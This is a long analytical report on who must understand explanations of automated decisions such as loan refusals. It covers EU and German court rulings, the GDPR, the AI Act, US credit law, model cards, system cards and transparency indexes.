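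Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, also argues that a lack of explanation may at times be justified. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, disagrees, but holds that the duty is to explain the decision rather than the software. On this view, organisations should avoid systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check outputs. In other roles, even an opaque system can support a decision that people are able to explain. A bank might use an opaque model to flag suspicious applications, while a loan officer examines the documents and bases any refusal on what they contain. The applicant could then get the real reasons without anyone having to explain the model. This only works if the officer actually makes the decision, which might not happen when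 there are two hundred flagged files a day to review.

### Too much work for too little power

Other critics accept that people have an interest in explanations but doubt that a right to them would help. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people the illusion of a remedy. To use an individual right, someone has to know about it, request the information, interpret it and act on it. This takes time, money and expertise, and many people who depend on welfare or cheap credit are short of all three. Online privacy is a discouraging precedent. Websites ask for consent, and a click counts as permission even though hardly anyone reads what they are consenting to.

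The explanations may also be least accurate for the people who ask for them. Simplified accounts of a model fit typical cases best, and a person baffled by a decision may well have an unusual record.

Edwards and Veale suggest thinking in terms of a right to better decisions. Regulators could pursue this by requiring companies to assess and test their systems in advance, which would take no effort from applicants. But much of the burden on applicants comes from having to ask for reasons. If a bank sends its reasons with every refusal, applicants don't have to seek them out, though they still have to interpret the letter and decide whether to complain. Better systems will also still make mistakes about individuals. If the software has counted somebody else's missed payment against an applicant, that applicant may be the only person who can tell.

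Consumer law has a longer and gloomier record with disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) attack the practice of requiring companies to inform people so that they can make better choices. In the version published in 2011, they attribute the failure to the politics behind such laws, the incentives of the companies that carry them out, and the difficulty people have in using the information. They add that these laws often harm the people they are meant to help. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

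That verdict is too sweeping. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure does seem to work, and Bubb's *TMI?*, another review of their book, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question. The United States requires washing instructions on clothes, and they are useful because they are short and answer a question the owner has at that moment. A refusal letter could be more like a washing label than a privacy policy, because it arrives once, concerns something the reader cares about, and can be brief.

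The record of fine print also partly supports a user-centred standard. A regulator who tested whether ordinary readers understood online terms would have rejected most of them. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a good case that plain language would not solve the problem. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, even people with fully correct explanations often predicted the AI's output wrongly.

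Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. One is that people can learn how a system treats them without being able to do anything about it. For example, an applicant who fully understands why a lender refused them is no better off if they can't appeal or borrow elsewhere. Another limit is that looking inside a system isn't enough to understand it, because its effects also depend on the people and institutions around it.

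This shows that understanding is not enough for accountability, but not that it is unnecessary. Vredenburgh makes the same point about welfare, where an explanation cannot overturn a denial of benefits without an appeals process, and an appeals process does little for people who can't tell whether they should appeal. Lawmakers who can fund only one should probably start with the appeals process, since some people will appeal on suspicion alone.

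### Faults that no single letter reveals

Individuals cannot see some faults, however well they understand their own case. Suppose that 1,000 applicants in each of two districts would repay a loan, and that the software wrongly refuses 50 of them in one district (5%) and 150 in the other (15%). Even if all 200 people received a true and clear letter about their own payments and applications, none of them could discover the disparity from it.

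Somebody has to compare the districts, which takes expertise as well as data. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so an analyst has to estimate it, for instance from refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, and judge how closely they resemble the rest. A document that allows this kind of check will be hard for most applicants to understand.

Mei and colleagues count fairness between groups among the things transparency should serve, but their user-centred condition is poorly suited to assessing it. The condition concerns the behaviour people see in their own dealings with a system. An applicant sees one refusal, while unfairness between groups exists only across many decisions.

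American discrimination law already relies on patterns for this reason. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb that the federal employment regulator uses for hiring. The regulator compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below about 80% as evidence of discrimination. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 applicants from one group and 35 of every 100 from another, the ratio is 70%, and the employer has to justify its procedure.

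Individual explanations can still help to reveal a pattern. Vredenburgh suggests that free advocates could collect them. One person who fails a personality test has little evidence, but an adviser who hears the same story from forty people with the same diagnosis has grounds for an investigation. The adviser can then explain the finding in terms that all forty understand. Laypeople need to understand that finding, but not the data behind it.

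### Gaming and trade secrets

Full disclosure can also help people game a score, such as by putting off other credit applications that would each lower it by ten points. Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations reduce this risk because they direct people towards what makes borrowers repay, and away from the stand-ins that a score uses. They only reduce it partly, since Vredenburgh also wants people to know the relevant rules. A careful borrower who didn't know the rules might apply to three banks to compare their terms, lose thirty points, and never know why.

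The risk that explaining a credit decision will help applicants manipulate their scores also depends on the scoring rule. If applicants respond to an explanation by paying their bills on time, the bank gains better customers. If a lender fears disclosure because its score is easy to manipulate, the score is weak, and applicants who can afford good advice may already be manipulating it.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit what the public sees than to limit what applicants get. A letter giving an applicant two reasons for a decision reveals little about how a model works. A complete technical record reveals far more, but a company can show it to a regulator or court without publishing it. The European Union's Court of Justice relied on this option in its 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, under which a court or regulator weighs a claimed trade secret against the applicant's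 right to information.

### Layers and intermediaries

Disclosing information in layers is one way to avoid choosing between audiences. In *Signs for Ethical AI*, Garcia-Gasulla, Cortés and colleagues (2020) propose a three-level scheme for any AI system open to the public. The top level consists of visual signs, modelled on traffic signs, that are always visible and that everyone should be able to read at a glance. The second level provides factsheets with limited detail, and the third provides all the available information. The scheme covers what happens to people's data, as well as the AI's purpose, capabilities and origin. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues designed it partly in response to website consent pop-ups, which they think are too technical and so intrusive that people dismiss them at once.

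For the loan, the top layer might be a symbol showing that software scored the application. The next could give the main reasons and instructions for objecting, and the last could contain the model's documentation and error rates. Layers solve the problem of length and let a curious applicant read further, but they don't ensure that the top layer fairly summarizes the bottom one. Most applicants will never read far enough to check.

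Someone else could check an AI system on the user's behalf. In *Transparent to whom?* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they see. Publishing a model's code or documentation does not create such an audience. The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a related conclusion about public institutions in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She doubted that more openness would bring more trust, since it can produce large amounts of unsorted information that few people can assess. She proposed "intelligent accountability", in which institutions give an account of their work to people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it.

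Some of these intermediaries, such as caseworkers, debt advisers and union representatives, help one person understand and fight one decision. Others, such as auditors, regulators and investigative journalists, examine the whole system on behalf of everyone it affects. It takes an auditor to find the difference in error rates between the bank's two districts, because debt advisers working separately would not find it, however many there were. The applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment needs an adviser, or just a clear letter, because finding that the software is accurate for 97% of applicants does not help that person.

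It therefore makes sense to judge different disclosures by different readers. The reasons for an individual decision should pass a test with people like those who receive them. These people should have the help they would have in real life and try to use the explanation for its purpose, such as spotting an error. Error rates and model documentation should pass a test with competent inspectors.

Relying on inspectors has its own risks. A regulator may lack staff who understand the technology, an auditor paid by the bank may not want to lose a client, and journalists tend to look at systems that make good stories. Ananny and Crawford's objection also applies to inspectors who, like applicants, have no power to demand changes. And if the public has to take an auditor's word, it must trust the auditor instead of the bank, which leaves the problem of trust unsolved. Applicants can form a view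 without following the auditor's statistics, but they need to be able to find out who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, and whether the bank changed anything as a result.

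## What laws and courts require an affected person to be told

European law already requires different disclosures for applicants and inspectors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. Under its Article 12, companies must provide the information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The information is for the "data subject", the person whose data the company processes, so after a refused loan, the applicant must be able to understand it. Other laws require disclosures to other readers, and some emphasize accuracy more than whether the reader can understand the information.

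### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading ruling on the applicant's right is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. The explanation was short and easy to follow, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

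Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the law. CK still received nothing more, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. This time an administrative court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

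- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

In the invented loan example, the applicant would receive their three inputs, the formula, and the values +40, −30 and −20. If the bank scored account history in bands, the applicant would also learn that, for example, anything from ten to fourteen years earns 40 points. An applicant who is good with figures could then recompute the 510 and catch a mistake. The Viennese court thought that people could verify what a company tells them only if it disclosed this much.

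The Court of Justice reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company does not meet its duty by merely sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail. A complicated system does not exempt a company from this duty.

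Under this user-centred standard, even a complete and accurate disclosure can fail. The ruling doesn't forbid formulas, though, so a bank could still print its one-line formula beneath a plain explanation of what counted against the applicant.

The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. One paragraph in the English version of the judgment requires only that people can understand which of their data the company used. The press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says they must be able to understand both which data were used and how. That fits the formal ruling better, because a list of data does not explain a procedure. The Court also suggested, but did not require, that the Viennese court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes the extent to which different data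 would have changed the result.

### What goes to the regulator

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. The court also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it normally denied access that would expose a trade secret.

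Under the ruling, the applicant gets a short account in plain language, and an official can see the formula. The Viennese court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. She can check that the agency's data about her are correct, and the agency must explain why its "equal weighting" result differed from the real one. But the ruling does not entitle her to the materials she would need to test that explanation against the calculation.

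An official who has the formula could run that test. Under the ruling, though, an official gets the formula only if the company claims that something in it needs protection, and the official's task is then to decide on access. If a company sends a clear but false letter and claims no secrets, the letter may never be compared with the software. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for an investigation, so they could make the comparison after a complaint. But someone who receives a plausible letter has little reason to complain.

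### When a score counts as a decision

The right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit agencies therefore cannot defend themselves by saying that they only send scores to lenders. Without this rule, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the一 lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have made the decision.

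That case began in July 2018, when a woman applied for a loan of 5,000 euros. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, gave the lender a score of 85.96%. The lender classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. A layperson could easily take 86% for a good mark. In 2020 Hesse's data protection commissioner decided that SCHUFA's general description of its method was enough. The administrative court in Wiesbaden disagreed in November 2025 and held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence, explain how changes in the data would alter the score, and say why 85.96% counted as high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court allowed an appeal.

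The commissioner, an expert regulator, found the general description adequate, but the applicant still could not tell why a person with a clean record was a high risk. The decision is a reason to be cautious about letting inspectors judge explanations on an applicant's behalf.

Courts disagree about how an applicant can prove that a lender relied on a score:

- In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, presumed reliance from the fact that lenders pay for the scores, and left it to the credit agency to prove otherwise. The claimant still had to show that a lender had turned her down.
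- OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) puts the burden on the claimant. In this notice, a higher regional court announced that it intended to reject an appeal by someone who had only a vague suspicion that a score had cost them a tenancy.
- Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), requires a specific decision that affected the person. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit rating in 2019 and could have refused him payment by instalments automatically. A lower court had upheld his right to an explanation without establishing whether the company did refuse him, so the judges overturned its decision.

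Under the stricter approach, applicants have to show that the score mattered before they can get an explanation, even though they want the explanation partly to find out whether it mattered. Lenders could solve this problem by saying in each refusal whether they relied on a score. The woman in the Bayreuth case had mostly received refusals without reasons.

### The score without each item

A woman had applied to several banks for loans of about 2,500 to 3,000 euros. The credit agency, which PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* identifies as SCHUFA, had told her what data it held but not how much each item had raised or lowered her scores. On 29 April 2025 the Bayreuth Regional Court (LG Bayreuth) ordered the agency to disclose each score it had sent to the lenders concerned, the data it had used, and what the score would have been without each item.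 If several similar items make no difference individually, the agency must group them and give the score without the whole group.

The court preferred this method to a mathematical derivation, which it thought would be useless to the claimant but valuable to anyone trying to copy the agency's system. Knowing how each item affected her score would help her avoid whatever lowered it. The judges presented their order as applying the Court of Justice's suggestion about different data.

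The method works well for the refused loan applicant. The table's middle column uses the bank's original formula. In the right-hand column, the bank instead deducts a flat 50 points from anyone with a missed payment, two recent credit applications, or both.

| Items left out | Original formula | Flat deduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 510 |
| Missed payment | 540 | 510 |
| Both recent applications | 530 | 510 |
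| Missed payment and both applications | 560 | 560 |

With the original formula, the applicant can add up the separate effects, 30 and 20 points, and see that they explain the missing 50. If the deduction is flat, leaving out either fault changes nothing, because the other is enough to trigger it. The court's grouping rule covers only items of a similar kind, and a missed payment is not obviously similar to a credit application. An agency could therefore follow the order and still tell the applicant that neither fault made any difference, even though together they led to the loan being refused.

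The court also awarded the claimant 3,000 euros, although it accepted that the banks might have refused her even if the agency had followed the law. The award compensated her for being powerless, because she was subject to automated processing without knowing which of her data counted for or against her, or how she should behave. On this reasoning, withholding such information can itself be a harm, whether or not the decision was wrong.

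Other courts have required companies to tell applicants less. In the same month, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a company does not have to explain the logic behind a score unless there has been an automated decision, and that it may also treat the algorithm as a trade secret.

### Germany's new scoring rule

In April, the German parliament passed a law that implements the EU's new consumer credit directive and adds section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, as the law firm Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) reports. The new statute takes effect on 20 November 2026. The directive gives borrowers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation from the lender when a credit check involves automated processing of their data. Section 37a concerns whoever calculates the score. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung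 und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by parliament's legal affairs committee, contains the section's text and the reasons for it.

The section bars scores from using people's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank transactions. On request, whoever calculates a score must tell the person, in clear and simple language:

- which personal data and criteria went into it
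- how the most influential criteria are weighted against one another
- how informative the person's own score is
- which scores they produced and who received them

They must keep the necessary information for a year so that they can answer requests. People can also contest a decision based on the score, give their view and have a human decide. The consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) calls the section Germany's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring.

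Weights are less helpful to an applicant than what LG Bayreuth ordered. An applicant who learns that missed payments count three times as heavily as recent applications still has to work out how that affected their own score. The third item goes further than the Bayreuth judgment, which refused to make the agency explain how informative its score was because a probability needs no further explanation.

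The committee seems to have had two very different readers in mind. It asks companies to choose language that suits their audience, for example where they expect readers with cognitive impairments. Two sentences later, it suggests that companies could convey how informative a score is by stating a Gini coefficient. This statistic measures how well a scoring system separates people who repay from people who default. Suppose that someone picks one borrower of each kind at random, and that the borrower who repaid has the higher score 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, the coefficient is

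2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6

The coefficient is 0 for a system no better than tossing a coin and 1 for a perfect one, which few applicants will know. More importantly, it describes the whole system, whereas the section is about the person's own score. The committee's other suggestion, to compare the person's score with those of other parts of the population, is much better. That comparison might have shown the woman in the SCHUFA case that her score of 85.96% was low.

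The committee also estimated, very roughly, how many people would use the right to contest. It assumed 8 million requests a year from individuals, of which 5% bring an unfavourable answer, and that 5% of those people object:

8,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 20,000

It allowed fifteen minutes for each objection, including gathering the data and writing the reply. That may be enough time to remove another person's missed payment from a file, but it is hardly enough to reconsider a borderline case.

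### Five sets of readers in the AI Act

Most of the disclosures the AI Act requires go to professionals. The table lists the Act's main transparency duties, with start dates that reflect a July 2026 amendment. For high-risk systems, the dates apply to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Corresponding duties for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, begin on 2 August 2028.

| Article | Who must disclose | Reader | What the reader should be able to do | Start |
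|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Developer of a high-risk system | Authorities | Assess whether the system complies with the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Developer of a high-risk system | Deployer | Interpret the output and use the system properly | 2 December 2027 |
| 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Developers who build the model into their own systems | Understand what the model can and cannot do, and meet their own duties | 2 August 2025 |
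| 50 | Developer or deployer, depending on the case | People who interact with AI or see certain content it made | Know that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Not stated | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The disclosure duties are worded for different readers. Article 11 requires technical documentation that gives authorities information in a "clear and comprehensive form", because an official assessing a system needs everything relevant, even if it takes weeks to read. Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand, and Article 53 requires information that gives other developers a good understanding of a model. Both set a standard for comprehension, but by professionals. Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, which is one that can perform many different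 tasks, like those behind chatbots. The model's technical documentation, which authorities can request, is separate from this summary and from voluntary records such as model cards.

Article 50, the part of the Act that most members of the public will notice, requires developers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. This is a lay standard, but it covers only the fact that the system is an AI. A loan applicant who chats with a bank's assistant would learn that it is a machine, but nothing about why the bank turned them down.

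The applicant needs Article 86 for that. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment did not obviously postpone Article 86, but the article depends on the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules start in December 2027, so applicants probably can't rely on the article before then.

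Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer reads the software's score but genuinely weighs the case before refusing the loan, the GDPR right may not apply, but the applicant could still ask the bank under Article 86 what part the software played. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

The article does not specify how much detail is enough, or who must be able to understand an explanation for it to be "clear". The natural reading is that the affected person must, and a court could use the GDPR ruling as a model. However, the bank can explain only what it knows. If it bought the software, its knowledge comes largely from the developer's instructions under Article 13, which have to be comprehensible to the bank. Information missing from those instructions, which the applicant never sees, can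 therefore also be missing from the bank's letter to the applicant.

### Specific reasons in American law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. A refused applicant therefore doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive, whereas the Austrian and some German judges require that proof.

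American law mainly requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, which the official commentary on Regulation B takes to include a reasonably understandable format. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at the address long enough. Lenders must also give a true reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

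A lender that uses a scoring system has to choose which factors to call the principal reasons. The commentary accepts various methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In the loan example, these two methods produce different principal reasons. The averages in this table are invented.

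| Factor | This applicant | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | +40 | +60 | +32 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −15 | −30 |
| Recent applications | −20 | −5 | −10 |
| Total score, starting from 520 | 510 | 560 | 512 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant scores 20 points lower on account history and 15 points lower on each of the other two factors, so the notice would list "length of account history" first. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls short only on recent applications, so the notice would give only that reason. Both notices would be true and specific. An applicant who received the second notice would hold off applying elsewhere, score 530 next time, and be refused again.

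A European counterfactual explanation would serve this applicant better because it identifies what would change the result. But the American notice is short, reaches people who would never think of demanding an explanation, and must give the lender's actual reasons. A lender whose model is too complex to produce such reasons is not exempt.

These requirements come from the statute, Regulation B and the regulation's official commentary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Withdrawing guidance changes how the agency interprets or enforces the law, but lenders' duty to give specific reasons does not depend on guidance.

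### Who checks whether readers understand

In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines on transparency under the GDPR, which come closest to explaining how a company should check whether people understand what it tells them. The guidelines advise that information is intelligible if an "average member of the intended audience" would understand it, so a company that deals with working professionals can assume more knowledge than one that deals with children. They suggest that a company that is unsure could use reader panels, run readability tests or talk to consumer groups.

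This makes the test more practical, since no bank can tailor its letters to every applicant. But a letter can pass the test even if many applicants don't understand it. If 60 of 100 refused applicants can tell from a letter what counted against them, the average reader arguably understands it, even though 40 applicants don't. The bank also has to pick the right audience, because its customers as a whole may know more about credit than the people it refuses.

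Testing whether people understand an explanation is only a suggestion, and courts have ruled without it. The judges in Bayreuth heard the claimant describe her refusals and how they made her feel, and took no other evidence. They then ruled that a list of what her score would have been without each item would be transparent and comprehensible enough. They may be right, but nobody had shown such a list to her or to anyone like her and asked what it meant. The Court of Justice was interpreting a regulation, so it had no reason to test whether people find counterfactuals easier to understand than formulas.

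Legal texts can therefore establish whose understanding counts, but they cannot show whether anyone understands. The Bayreuth order requires the agency to reveal the scores but does not mention the bank's pass mark. Without it, an applicant may well blame the missed payment alone for the refusal, and the judgment does not show how many readers would make that mistake.

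## Developer documentation and user-centred standards compared

Developers already publish a lot about their AI systems, mostly in formats that researchers designed for other professionals. A datasheet describes the data behind a system, a model card describes one trained model, and a system card accompanies the release of a new general-purpose model. These formats began as voluntary, unlike the technical files that the AI Act requires. A few standards are instead based on the needs of a specified reader.

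### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet groups its questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They wrote it for dataset creators and people who build things with datasets, but add that policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data are included may also find it valuable.

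For the loan software, a datasheet would describe the records of earlier borrowers and state whether anyone notified them about the collection and whether they can withdraw their consent. Those borrowers would want both answers, but the datasheet goes to people considering reusing the data. Writing a datasheet can also do some good even if no one else reads it. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the questions to make creators reflect, and perhaps change their plans, before they collect any data.

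*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for each released model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The "factors" are the groups and conditions for which performance may vary, and the central idea is to report results separately for each. One sample card covers software that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

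Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for a model card, starting with AI practitioners and ending with "impacted individuals", who might use a card to pursue remedies. The sample cards would not help these individuals much, because they report false discovery rates, confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling and a statistic called pinned AUC with little or no explanation. The paper leaves the study of how different readers interpret cards to future work. It also acknowledges that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommends outside audits as well.

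### System cards

System cards have grown far beyond two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The June card for the previous generation had 319 pages. At 400 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, 200 pages would take about five and a half hours to read.

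A lay reader can learn something useful from the first page of the September card, which explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. A user whose biology question Fable has refused can find a likely reason there. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the 319-page card, describes system cards in general as covering safety, alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and model welfare. The review aims to be broadly readable but still assumes some familiarity with such cards, and it advises confused readers to ask an AI model. The reviewer also admits to skipping over various things.

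For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a full system card on 3 September and, separately, a shorter numbered list of the most important things to know. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model has reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. It explains this to mean that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Most adults could follow that explanation. The overview also says that OpenAI strengthened its protections accordingly, but readers cannot judge this claim without test results.

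OpenAI also changed the long document after publication. The change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that on 9 September the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and expanded on their limitations, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caveat matters to ordinary users as much as to specialists, but anyone who read the card at release would have had to return six days later to see the expanded version.

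### What audits of model cards found

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as of October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
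|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average model card had 191 words. Developers mostly described how they had trained the model, which helps other developers reproduce or adapt it. They much less often described where it fails. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses.

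The evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had invented the format largely to break results down by group. The loan software wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants in one district and 15% in the other, so a card that gave only the overall figure of 10% would hide the gap.

A keyword search can find a section on limitations but cannot judge it, so a vague warning may count as much as a measured error rate. Some sections are also weak evidence of what developers care about. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched text that model-building tools insert automatically.

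The data are also four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assessed 100 newer cards from the same site. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered uses the model is unsuitable for, and about 20% covered interpretability. The evaluation figure is far higher than in the older audit, but the samples and methods differ too much to establish a trend. In both audits, technical description was more common than information about limits.

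Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team tracked weekly downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. However, downloads measure how many people, mostly developers, chose a model. They don't measure whether those people understood the card, which could have attracted them by looking professional.

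### What the transparency index rewards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of the best-known scorecard for AI companies. It scored 13 companies that make foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build on. The index has 100 indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources that went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. They settled the rest by discussion, and companies could then respond.

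The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the drop came from changes to the indicators. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several stricter. Some companies did withhold information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

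A company earns most points by making a specific fact public. IBM received one for stating that its Granite 3 8B model cost about 10 million dollars, which could interest an economist or a competitor but would not help someone who was refused a loan. To earn a point for reproducible evaluations, a company has to release the code and prompts. These requirements are sensible for outside experts, but no indicator requires a company to show that ordinary readers understand what it publishes.

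The original index came slightly closer to doing so. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave companies points for illustrating a model's limitations, risks and safeguards in ways the general public could understand. It also gave points for telling users they were dealing with AI, giving reasons when penalising a user, and having an appeals process. None of these indicators appears under its old name in the 2025 list, which instead gives points for a taxonomy of risks, a mapping of safeguards to those risks, and statistics on how often companies enforce their rules.

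Wan and colleagues had good reason to tighten the index's criteria, since companies had earned points for statements too broad to be useful, such as that a language model can generate text. But they did so by asking for detail that experts can use. Even the 2023 criteria relied on the scorers' opinion of what the public would understand.

Companies do score better on subjects that users encounter directly. On average, they earned 69% of the points for acceptable-use policies, compared with 15% for the properties of their training data. Every company published its terms of use, which earns a point whether or not anyone reads them. Wan and colleagues note that such terms can help a company defend itself in court.

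Business customers may have more influence than the public over what companies disclose. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that, on average, the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing resources as the other nine. That group is small, though, and IBM's perfect score on this part raises its average considerably.

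Six companies did not submit reports for the index, so its team searched for their disclosures and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information the team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the team found information the agent had missed for eight. If specialists working from a checklist overlook this much published material, a customer has little chance of finding the answer to a particular question.

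### Standards that name a reader

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four principles: a system should give reasons for its outputs, the reasons should be "meaningful", they should be accurate, and the system should operate only within the limits of what it can do reliably. An explanation is meaningful if its intended recipients understand it, so a detailed, accurate account may fail with some audiences. Accuracy is a separate principle, close to faithfulness, so a clear but false explanation would also fail.

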